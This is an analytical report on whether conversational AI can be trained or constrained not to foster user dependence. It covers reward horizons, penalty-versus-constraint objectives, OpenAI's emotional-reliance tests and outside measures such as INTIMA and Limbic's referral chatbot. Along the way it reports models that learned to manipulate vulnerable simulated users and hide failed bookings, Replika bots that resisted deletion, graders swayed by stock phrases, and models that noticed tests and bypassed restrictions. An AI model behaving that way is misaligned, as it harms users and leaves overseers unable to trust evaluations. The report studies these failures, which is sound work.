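# Non-dependence as a training objective or constraint for conversational AI

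## Dependence, training signals and what an objective has to specify

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train to give useful and agreeable replies. People ask them for help with code and homework, but also with worries, quarrels and loneliness. So researchers, companies and legislators have begun to ask whether training or law could keep assistants from making users increasingly dependent on them. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to define dependence, work out how to detect it, and decide how much of an assistant's other merits to give up to reduce it.

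A user might write to an assistant every evening to ask whether she has offended someone at work. The assistant finds nothing alarming in her account and kindly tells her so. Each reply is good on its own. A friend might say the same, and she would probably give it a thumbs-up. But by the third month, she might ask before sending an email as well as after, no longer call the sister who used to hear these stories, and sleep badly when the service is down. No single reply caused this, and a grader who sees one reply at a time will not detect it. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, call this pattern reassurance dependence.

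Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one behaviour that they associate with emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages.

### Where the training signal comes from

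Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it to imitate examples of good replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights.

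Many of the scores come from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would pick. Its prediction serves as the reward. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies against written criteria, or take feedback directly from users. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o. The update flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes a method for learning directly from users' everyday conversations, including their long-term history and passing remarks.

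Each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that cannot be measured directly. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes how the reward usually keeps climbing while the quality people care about peaks and then declines. When a model scores well on the proxy without achieving the goal, researchers call this specification gaming.

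The signal also has a horizon, the stretch of time over which a reply's consequences count towards the reward. Training on single replies has a horizon of one reply. Training on whole conversations extends it, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard form. At each turn t the assistant sees the history so far, sends a message and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>, which may depend on what the user does next. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that training raises the sum

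r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …

With γ at 0.95, a reward twenty turns away counts for 36% of its value, and one a hundred turns away for 0.6%.

In practice the cut-off often comes sooner, when the conversation ends. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained assistants at Google Research against simulated users who rate every reply from 1 to 5, with the average rating over the conversation as the reward. The simulators had learned to rate from scores that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned after reading real chats, so the reward relies on a model's estimates of people's satisfaction. Even if those estimates were perfect, the reward would not include any effect on the user after the last message.

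Consider two possible replies to the worried user. One reassures her and scores 5. The other points out that she has asked the same thing every night this week and suggests she ring her sister. It scores 3, though it would leave her better off in a month. With a horizon of one conversation, training favours the reassuring reply because the later benefit isn't counted. Setting γ closer to 1 helps only if somebody observes how she is doing a month later. Even then, the training procedure has to work out which of the ninety evenings contributed to the outcome. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify this credit-assignment problem as one reason developers fall back on dense, immediate signals.

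In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and behaved appropriately with the rest. The researchers had designed the vulnerable users to be gullible or overdependent, so the experiment shows that training on user approval can produce this behaviour but doesn't estimate how often it does.

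A test of a commercial preference model gave a milder result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment, which they define as an assistant distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They wrote 360 prompts that invite such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, although users gave disempowering conversations more thumbs-up than average. Disempowerment is broader than dependence, but a carefully built preference model probably doesn't encourage dependence in the way raw thumbs-up ratings might, and probably does little to prevent it.

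### What counts as dependence

For measurement purposes, dependence is a user's growing need for an assistant. It can appear as distress without the assistant, lost ability to cope alone, or displacement, in which the user spends time with or confides in the assistant instead of other people. These signs require different instruments.

Distress is the easiest sign of dependence to ask about. The questionnaire in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) includes the item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes one about whether losing the AI would feel like losing an important person. Such items rely on users knowing and admitting how they feel, and a company cannot present them after every reply.

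Transcripts are plentiful by comparison. Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade conversations for reliance and dependency on a scale from none, where the assistant is one tool among many, to severe, where the user cannot get through the day without it. Their privacy rules limited them to one transcript at a time, so they could not tell whether a user's dependence was "growing", as the definition requires, because that takes at least two transcripts.

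Nguyen and colleagues used users' longer chat histories to test whether open language models could detect the 14 behaviours in their coding scheme. The models did satisfactorily on 12 but missed every instance of compulsive return to the assistant and of users saying they had no need to talk to others. The whole collection contained only one and five examples of these, respectively, too few to test the detectors fairly, but these two behaviours are the closest to what the definition is meant to capture. The most common behaviour by far was sharing one's private life, at 35.5% of all coded instances, so a penalty that added up the codes would fall most heavily on users who confide in the assistant.

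Much reliance is harmless, and some is welcome. A programmer who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Askell and Carlsmith use this case in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and they accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Their document also allows emotional support, provided Claude shows that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Sharma and colleagues add that people with satellite navigation don't need the skill of steering by the stars, so losing it does them no harm. Nguyen and colleagues hold that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without undermining anyone's well-being, and reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or destructive of autonomy. They found harm linked to the AI relationship in only 10.5% of conversations, far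 fewer than contained the behaviours they studied. A measure that counts hours or messages would therefore classify many contented users as harmed.

### Socioaffective alignment

One weakness of the reflective endorsement test is that the assistant may have shaped the person doing the reflecting. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) build on this point in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They argue that a lasting relationship with an assistant changes both what a user wants and how she judges what she gets, whereas alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, usually treats her goals as fixed and formed outside the conversation. In training terms, the relationship alters both the reward function and the reward signal. They call aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence socioaffective alignment.

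They call the corresponding failure social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, gaining short-term reward, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Their everyday example is flattery, and a starker one is Replika chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Training on approval can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

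Kirk and colleagues then name conflicts within the user that any training target has to settle. Present comfort competes with later competence. An assistant can help a person choose or make the choice for her. Its companionship may ease loneliness while weakening the relationships that would have relieved it. The paper is conceptual, with no experiment or formula, and it leaves open how to weigh short-term interests against long-term ones. For training, it is mostly useful as a warning about what not to rely on. If a user's ratings rise as her need for the assistant grows, developers cannot also use those ratings to check whether the need is good for her.

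### Objective, penalty and constraint

Let R stand for everything the developer already rewards and D for measured dependence. A developer can leave D out, put a price on it, or cap it:

- maximise R
- maximise R − λD
- maximise R subject to D ≤ d

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase. If the objective is R alone, errors in measuring D have no effect on training because D is not included, and users end up with whatever level of dependence accompanies the highest R.

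With λ at 2, training favours a reply that adds one unit of dependence only if it also adds more than two units of R. The penalty does nothing to discourage dependence that the measure of D overlooks, and it discourages any other behaviour that the measure wrongly includes. If a detector mistakes confiding for dependence, training will make the assistant cold. Safety led to a similar problem in chat models. Lambert recalls models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

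Manir and Oates tested an objective that penalizes dependence. Their formula rewards support for the user's autonomy (weight 1) and supportiveness (0.35), and subtracts dependency risk (1) and coercion risk (1.25). A small language model wrote five candidate replies, four classifiers scored them, and the system sent the reply with the highest total. On 200 synthetic test dialogues, the total rose from 0.162 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.412 with this method, but dependency risk fell only from 2.327 to 2.301. A version trained on preferences derived from the same formula had a dependency risk of 2.299. Multiplying each change by its weight shows that, for the system that chose among five replies, lower coercion risk accounted for about 0.20 of the 0.25 gain and lower dependency risk for less than 0.03. The system was built for what they call "support without dependency", but it improved mainly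 by becoming less coercive. A weighted sum permits this because a gain on any term raises the total.

A constraint is a limit d on D that training must respect however much R would gain by breaking it. Under standard mathematical conditions, every d has some λ that leads to the same solution, but the matching λ can change when circumstances do. If a new model becomes much better at pleasing people, a fixed λ allows more dependence, while a fixed d does not. However, a constraint gives no incentive to reduce D below the limit, so training will tend to settle right at it.

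Bad measurement harms a constraint differently. If the detector catches only half of the real dependence, a limit of d allows 2d while the training record shows full compliance. If the detector overestimates dependence, the limit blocks ordinary warmth, however beneficial. Limiting average dependence can also hide severe cases. If D runs from 0 to 1 and the cap on its average is 0.05, a system that leaves 2% of its users wholly dependent and the rest unaffected scores 0.02 and passes. Such concentration is plausible, since five conversations in Nguyen and colleagues' data contained 60.7% of all messages coded for overreliance. A cap meant to protect the worried user has to apply to each user, over months.

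### Measure, gaming and cost

Any attempt to train or constrain an assistant not to foster dependence raises three questions. How would anyone measure dependence? How could a system or company satisfy that measure without preventing dependence? How much capability, user satisfaction or market position would be lost?

A developer checking for the downsides of training against dependence has to look beyond the average rating, because the users who lose out may be those who benefited from their reliance. Manir and Oates report no loss of supportiveness, but they measured it with one of their own classifiers.

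Either the model or the company can game the measure. The model does so when training produces replies that score well with the grader but don't benefit the user. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their own grader sometimes passed one of two replies with identical advice only because it added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase while still deciding everything for the user. The remedy is to use better graders, along with tests that are kept out of training.

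A company can still report a flattering number by choosing which conversations to average over. Sharma and colleagues found that about 40% of Claude conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those showed disempowerment potential, compared with roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An average over all conversations will therefore look reassuring even if lonely users are harmed. The company can also report shorter sessions while people open more of them.

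The closest evidence on company metrics is the April 2025 episode, which suggests misjudgement and shows no sign of deceit. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not included it in its pre-launch tests. The tests it did run looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. A firm under commercial pressure could deliberately leave the same gap in its testing, and only outsiders with access to data on individual users over time would be able to tell.

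## OpenAI's rule against emotional reliance and its graded tests

In October 2025, OpenAI closed part of that gap by defining what it regards as unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT, training the default model against it, and adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before a release. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the policy and the first results. This is the simplest form of non-dependence a company can train for, because it concerns only what the assistant writes.

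The policy separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns of use, such as signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This description covers displacement and some kinds of distress, but not the loss of a user's ability to cope alone. The woman who asks every evening whether she has offended a colleague would fit it if she stopped calling her sister and told the assistant so. She probably wouldn't fit it if she only had the assistant check every email, even if she no longer trusted her own judgement.

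OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users, so the same rate would now mean about 1.5 million people. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method can move the figures a lot when conditions are this rare. It also warned that a detector has to raise some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. If a detector caught every attached user and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would still flag nearly seven unaffected people for each attached one. An assistant that acted on those flags would urge many people who have no problem to see their friends more.

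### How OpenAI and Anthropic word the rule

In the same month, OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The model should support users' relationships with other people and avoid language that could isolate users or encourage emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on the model can switch it off. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, stated that the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real-world relationships.

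Askell and Carlsmith take a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which requires Claude to show it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support". They don't want Claude to optimise for engagement or reliance, and they want people to return to it only for the reasons they would return to a trusted friend. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, provided there are no signs of a risk of harm.

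OpenAI's one-line rule is easier to grade than Anthropic's because a grader can look for a sentence that encourages exclusivity. But an assistant can obey it literally by saying nothing about the user's other relationships. Anthropic's version calls for a positive sign of care, which an assistant could supply by adding one kind sentence to the end of an otherwise unchanged reply. A model can comply with either document while the user continues to lose friends.

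### Grading the replies

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work by writing ideal replies to difficult prompts, rating replies from different models and advising on the general approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies. It used them both to train the model and to track its performance, so a higher score shows first of all that the model has learned to follow the guides.

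The apparent size of the improvement depends on who graded the answers. Clinicians who reviewed 507 answers to conversations showing emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model that many users missed when OpenAI withdrew it. On more than 1,000 hard conversations, automated graders scored the new model at 97% compliance and the August version of GPT-5 at 50%, a reduction in failures of about 95%. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies fell by about 80% in recent production traffic. The baselines differ, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the clinicians' figure deserves the most weight, and it is by far the smallest. It is also a relative reduction, so if GPT-4o had given undesired answers in half of those conversations, the new model would still have done so in 29% of them.

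The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health, self-harm and reliance answers. This is respectable but not high, since two people marking at random would agree half the time if each called half of the answers undesired. A gap of two or three points between models on the automated test is therefore much smaller than the disagreement among the experts whose judgement the test should reproduce.

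OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the automated result more exactly, as a rise from 0.507 to 0.976 on a metric called "not_unsafe". The score is the share of outputs in which an LLM judge finds nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. In its announcement, OpenAI described the same result as compliance with its desired behaviour, which sounds like a higher standard. If a lonely user said that nobody else understood him, a reply containing only an unrelated recipe would be useless to him but might well count as "not unsafe".

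In OpenAI's own example of a good reply, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks him, says it is "really glad" he enjoys talking with it, and explains that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them. It mentions that real people can surprise and challenge him. Then it offers to be there whenever he wants to think out loud and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

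This is a considerate reply to a stranger, and the closing question might uncover something useful, such as a fear of being judged. But the reply also claims a feeling, promises constant availability and gives him a reason to keep typing. It doesn't name a particular person he might talk to or suggest a step towards talking to one. The claim of gladness is relationship-seeking by this report's definition because it invites a personal bond, even though the message also disclaims one.

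Measured capability fell slightly between the August and October versions. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions, dropped from 0.46 to 0.44, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The update changed other behaviour too, so the reliance training may not have caused either change. OpenAI reported no measure of user satisfaction alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether the training made users less satisfied, which is probably what a company would worry about most.

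### The scores after October 2025

OpenAI has kept testing for reliance but has changed the test. The table shows selected scores, where 1 means that no graded reply broke the policy.

| Published | What the judge graded | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Final reply in fixed hard conversations | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 |
| | | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 |
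| November 2025 | Final reply in fixed hard conversations | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.688 |
| | | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 |
| | | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| August 2026 | Every reply to simulated adversarial users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 |
| August 2026 | Hard cases under the stricter rules for under-18s | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.927 |
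| October 2026 | Hard cases under the stricter rules for under-18s | GPT-6 Luna | 0.734 |

The August version of GPT-5 appears twice, with scores 18 points apart. OpenAI had said that its measurements would evolve and might not be comparable over time. The effect of the change in measurement is larger here than most of the differences between models, so only scores published together can safely be compared.

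OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls the drop from 0.986 to 0.945 a slight regression, but it means that failures rose from 1.4% to 5.5% of hard cases, or about fourfold. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating.

The same addendum allows a check on the test, because OpenAI also estimated how often undesired replies occurred in real conversations during trials in which some users received the new models. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, the score on the hard cases fell from 0.812 to 0.785, but undesired replies to real users became less frequent, with high statistical confidence. The hard cases are typically very long conversations in which earlier models have already replied badly, so they mostly test whether a model can recover from those replies, a situation that rarely arises with ordinary users.

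By August 2026 OpenAI was testing for emotional reliance in adults with simulated users who react to the model's replies, and it graded every message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores of 0.961 and 0.965 for the two new models, against 0.989 for their predecessor. The company found no statistically significant difference and saw no increase in undesired replies in its live trials. But even with a high score per message, many long conversations can contain a violation. If violations occurred at random, 76% of conversations with 25 replies would be free of them at a score of 0.989, and only 37% at 0.961. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so the actual percentages would be higher.

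The largest recorded fall in reliance scores was in the category for under-18s. GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor's score in that category in September 2026. In October, OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Luna to people on its free and cheapest plans. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cited OpenAI's safety report as showing that the new model scored 0.734 in the same category, down from 0.927 for the Luna model it replaced. The share of failures on hard cases therefore rose from about 7% to 27%. A company can evidently train this behaviour into one model and lose much of it in the next, which is a good reason to repeat the test at every release.

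### Instruments from outside the company

OpenAI's hard cases come from its own users' conversations, so outsiders cannot easily rerun them. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, built a public alternative in *INTIMA* (2025). They defined 31 companionship behaviours in four categories, based on psychological theories of attachment and users' posts about their relationships with chatbots, and turned these into 368 prompts. A grader codes each reply as reinforcing companionship, which includes claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking; maintaining boundaries, which includes referring the user to other people and resisting the role of a person; or neutral.

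INTIMA tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, all of them now old. Every model showed companionship-reinforcing behaviour much more often than boundary-keeping, although they differed in which sensitive situations they handled with more restraint. INTIMA's codes can record both kinds of behaviour in one reply, which a pass mark hides. OpenAI's sample reply, for example, would earn a boundary code for pointing to real people and probably a reinforcing code for being "really glad". However, INTIMA's prompts are single messages, and a warm answer to one message does most people no harm. Training against the reinforcing codes would make an assistant colder, but might not make anyone less dependent on it.

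*AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) describes a second language model that reads a chatbot conversation as it unfolds and checks for parasocial cues, meaning signs of a one-sided bond of the kind people form with celebrities. The model assesses the conversation five times and raises an alarm only if all five assessments find such cues. In a test on thirty synthetic dialogues, some parasocial, some only sycophantic and some neutral, it flagged every parasocial dialogue, usually within the first few exchanges, and raised no false alarms.

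Such a screen could block a reply before the user sees it, which makes it a constraint in the strict sense. But the trial used only thirty dialogues. Even if all thirty had been harmless, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of around 10%, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases among ChatGPT's users. The dialogues were also written to be either parasocial or not, whereas the worried user's conversations in her third month look much like those in her first.

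### Passing the test without the goal

The easiest way to satisfy a rule about replies is to add a stock disclaimer. An assistant can learn to say that it is no replacement for friends whenever a user sounds attached, and change nothing else. The phrase "but you know best" swayed Sharma and colleagues' grader, which shows how easily stock wording can influence a judge. The first reminder may prompt some thought, but the user has probably stopped reading it by the twentieth. A judge that sees one conversation at a time can't detect this repetition and will give all twenty full marks.

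A model might also behave well mainly in situations that resemble a test. In 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The study did not test reliance, but the same weakness seems likely there. For example, someone who writes a love story with the assistant every night may never write anything resembling the hard cases in OpenAI's test.

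Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks in simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. 华尔街见闻 reported that, in other tests, OpenAI found models using the belief that their surroundings were synthetic as a reason to bypass restrictions. Recognising a test can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it. Nobody has shown that this distorts the reliance scores, but a simulated user who grows steadily more devoted over an hour is probably fairly easy to spot. OpenAI's estimates from live traffic guard against this problem better, and they would be more convincing if outsiders could check them.

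A model that sets a sensible boundary in its second reply may also abandon it by the sixtieth, as it adapts to the user's tone and to its own earlier warmth. OpenAI's move to grading every message addresses this drift within a conversation. It doesn't help with a user who opens a new chat each evening, because each test begins with no history of earlier chats.

### When judges filter the training data

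An obvious remedy is to place the judge earlier, so that bad replies never enter training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2024, in the experiments where a small model learned to exploit simulated users who rewarded this with a thumbs-up. Besides therapy-style conversations, the experiments covered travel booking, advice on risky actions and political discussion. In the booking setting, the model learned to hide failed bookings from users. The researchers then had another language model review the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the next round of training. In a separate attempt, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training.

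Both measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. This happens because the veto removes only the conversations that the judge flags as harmful. The reward still favours whatever pleases the user, so training reinforces pleasing behaviour that the judge misses. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also largely failed to detect the manipulative models.

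The experiments are now two years old, and later evidence is mixed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supported the worry about raw user ratings, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the concerns that update raised. Sharma and colleagues' milder result with a standard preference model weakened that worry. The fairly narrow lesson for a reliance rule is that a judge works best as a safeguard when the underlying reward doesn't encourage the behavior the judge is meant to prevent. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight its reliance training carries against the signals for user approval.

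### From the reply to the user

All of these instruments grade the assistant's text. OpenAI's published results don't measure the effect on the user, which matters more. An 80% fall in non-compliant replies would be consistent with the share of attached users falling, staying at 0.15% or rising. None of the scores measure referral uptake, meaning whether the user actually contacts the person suggested, such as a sister.

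Replies that follow the rule could also leave a user just as reliant on AI, or more so. An assistant that mentions her friends gently and at the right moment may seem wiser and more trustworthy, and so become the one she prefers to confide in. Or she may feel rebuffed and move to a companion app with no such rule, which would improve ChatGPT's figures without improving her life.

OpenAI already has most of what it would need to test whether its rule against emotional reliance works. Before a launch, it gives different models to different groups of users and compares the replies they receive. It could keep the groups separate for three months and compare the users instead, measuring how many show signs of exclusive attachment and how many say they have someone else to talk to.

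## Rewarding an assistant for getting users to human help

A company willing to follow its users for three months could also reward the assistant when the worried user actually calls her sister. This would address displacement more directly than grading the reply, because the call is itself time spent with another person.

### Four events that could earn the reward

A developer could reward an assistant when it suggests that a user seek human help, when the user contacts someone, when that contact turns out to have been needed, or when the user ends up better off. The later events are much harder to observe.

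The company can count an assistant's suggestions to seek human help from the transcript alone. OpenAI's graders measure such suggestions, as does INTIMA's code for redirecting a user to a human.

The company can log a click on a clinic's link, but only the user and the clinic know whether she got through. To count contacts, the company would need the clinic to report that she had arrived, which requires her permission and a shared identifier such as a referral code. The clinic is unlikely to learn on its own that a chatbot referred her. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a survey of young people, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody they had done so.

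Deciding whether a user needed human help takes a clinical judgement, usually made after an assessment, and the AI company would have to receive that judgement as health data. These judgements would cover only the people who reached a service. To find users the assistant should have referred but didn't, someone would also have to assess a sample of those it didn't refer.

Showing that a referral improved a user's outcome requires measuring the user's symptoms or social life at least twice, some months apart. It also requires comparing the user with similar users who had no referral, since many people recover anyway. Therapy services often collect such measurements, but nobody collects them when a user talks to a sister.

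### Two policies compared

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 100 need help. Policy A refers 90 of the users who need help and 50 of those who don't. Among the users it refers, 40% of those who need help make contact, as do 10% of those who don't. Policy B refers everyone. People tend to ignore a message that everybody gets, so only 10% of each group make contact.

| Rewarded event | Policy A | Policy B |
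|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 140 | 1,000 |
| Contacts | 41 | 100 |
| Needed contacts | 36 | 10 |

Training on either suggestions or contacts would favour policy B, although 26 fewer people who need help would reach it under B. Checking that the contacts took place doesn't solve this, because B's lead on contacts comes from the 900 people who don't need help. B would keep that lead as long as more than about 3.4% of them followed the suggestion.

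A developer might instead reward the share of contacts that were needed, which is 88% for A and 10% for B. But if an assistant referred only its ten most obvious cases and four of those people made contact, it would score 100% while helping only four people. Rewarding the number of needed contacts and subtracting a little for each unneeded one is safer. With a deduction of 0.2, A scores 35 and B scores −8.

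The table has no row for outcomes because crediting the assistant for them requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. If 20 of A's 36 people would have called a clinic anyway, the assistant deserves credit for at most 16. Rewarding good outcomes without this comparison would also favour referring people with mild problems, who are most likely to recover.

### Limbic, a chatbot built to refer

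The largest body of evidence on a chatbot that gets people to human help comes from Limbic Access, which the company Limbic sells to NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for treating anxiety and depression. The chatbot sits on a therapy service's website and helps visitors refer themselves. It asks about eligibility and symptoms, using standard questionnaires, and sends the answers to the service's health records. If a patient reports suicidal intent, it directs them to emergency services and alerts the therapy service, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026).

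Limbic's chatbot has a much easier job than a general assistant. Its users have already come to a therapy website, there is one service to refer them to, and a completed conversation is a recorded contact. ChatGPT's users may have come for help with an email and may live anywhere. The Limbic studies compare ways of referring patients and don't test a model trained with referrals as its reward, so they can show only that a chatbot's design affects how many people make contact.

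The main study, published by Habicht and colleagues in 2024, compared 14 services that adopted Limbic with 14 similar services that used an online form. It covered about 129,400 patients over the three months before and the three months after each launch. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the Limbic services and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others, according to *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an article on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf. The published increases are 15% and 6%, but the Limbic counts give an increase of 17.5%. Dividing the rise by the later total gives 15%, which may explain the discrepancy. Had the Limbic services grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals.

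The increase was larger in some minority groups. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% in the Limbic services and fell by 5% in the comparison services. Referrals rose by 39% among Asian and Asian British people, compared with 8% in the comparison services, and by 40% among Black and Black British people, compared with 4%. In their written feedback, patients from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than other patients did. Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the online form involved no human either. She suggests that the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people answering a long list of questions, some of them painful. The chatbot probably made it easier for some patients to reach human help.

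The services chose whether to adopt Limbic, so the keener ones might have grown faster anyway. The comparison with matched services reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out, and three months is a short time. Habicht and colleagues also mostly counted contacts. Sin questions what extra referrals achieve, warning that they may just move the bottleneck further along, though the study found no significant change in waiting times during the period it covered.

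### From referral to recovery

A separate study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, followed 64,862 patients of nine services through to the end of treatment. A third of them came through Limbic. The Limbic patients waited an average of 75.6 days for treatment, five days less than the others, and 21.9% dropped out, compared with 26.7% of the others. Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of the Limbic group recovered, compared with 27.4% of the rest.

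Doubling recovery would be a very large effect for a referral tool, and a detail in the same study makes it doubtful that Limbic achieved it. The tool is supposed to help by giving clinicians the patient's answers beforehand, so that they can prepare better. But 46.9% of Limbic patients who gave only the minimum information still recovered, although they waited longer for their assessments than patients from other routes and the assessments took nearly as long. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something else, most likely differences between people who use a chatbot and people who come by telephone or through a doctor. Limbic's patients had somewhat milder problems. The study adjusted for this but had no demographic data on the comparison group.

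NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, was similarly cautious in its later evaluation. Its *Recommendations* allow services to use Limbic for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and state that such tools are "not expected to directly affect service user outcomes". Its *Committee discussion* notes that most of the evidence came from the companies or from authors affiliated with them. The committee also found too little evidence about people who couldn't get into the service or whom the service sent elsewhere. These people include the unneeded contacts in the invented example.

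Users who get a referral may still miss the appointment. *An evaluation of the use of automated chatbots within one psychological therapy* (Mutale, Karanika‐Murray and colleagues, 2026) studied two other chatbots, which one provider offered to 4,329 patients waiting for a first assessment. Patients liked the chatbots, but a control group of 4,333 who didn't use one missed and cancelled fewer appointments. The groups may have differed from the start, but a company that counted only referrals would not have seen the difference in attendance.

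Assistant companies have a commercial reason to stop there. According to NICE's *Information about the technologies*, about 40% of Talking Therapies services use Limbic and pay between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral. If an assistant company earned £5 per contact, policy A would bring in £205 and policy B £500. NHS staff limit the damage by checking each referral, but their time is part of the cost.

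### Whether users of general assistants follow the suggestion

In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. People seem less likely to follow advice to seek human help, at least when that help is a telephone helpline.

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI, usually ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. Half had never tried a helpline before. The respondents volunteered through a mental health charity and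 described one memorable episode each, so the percentages are a poor guide to users in general. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have talked to a friend anyway.

A larger survey suggests that it matters whom the assistant recommends. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89.1% of them, and nearly all of these people thought it should. But these suggestions had no detectable link to contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. These suggestions were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional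 than suggestions of professional help were.

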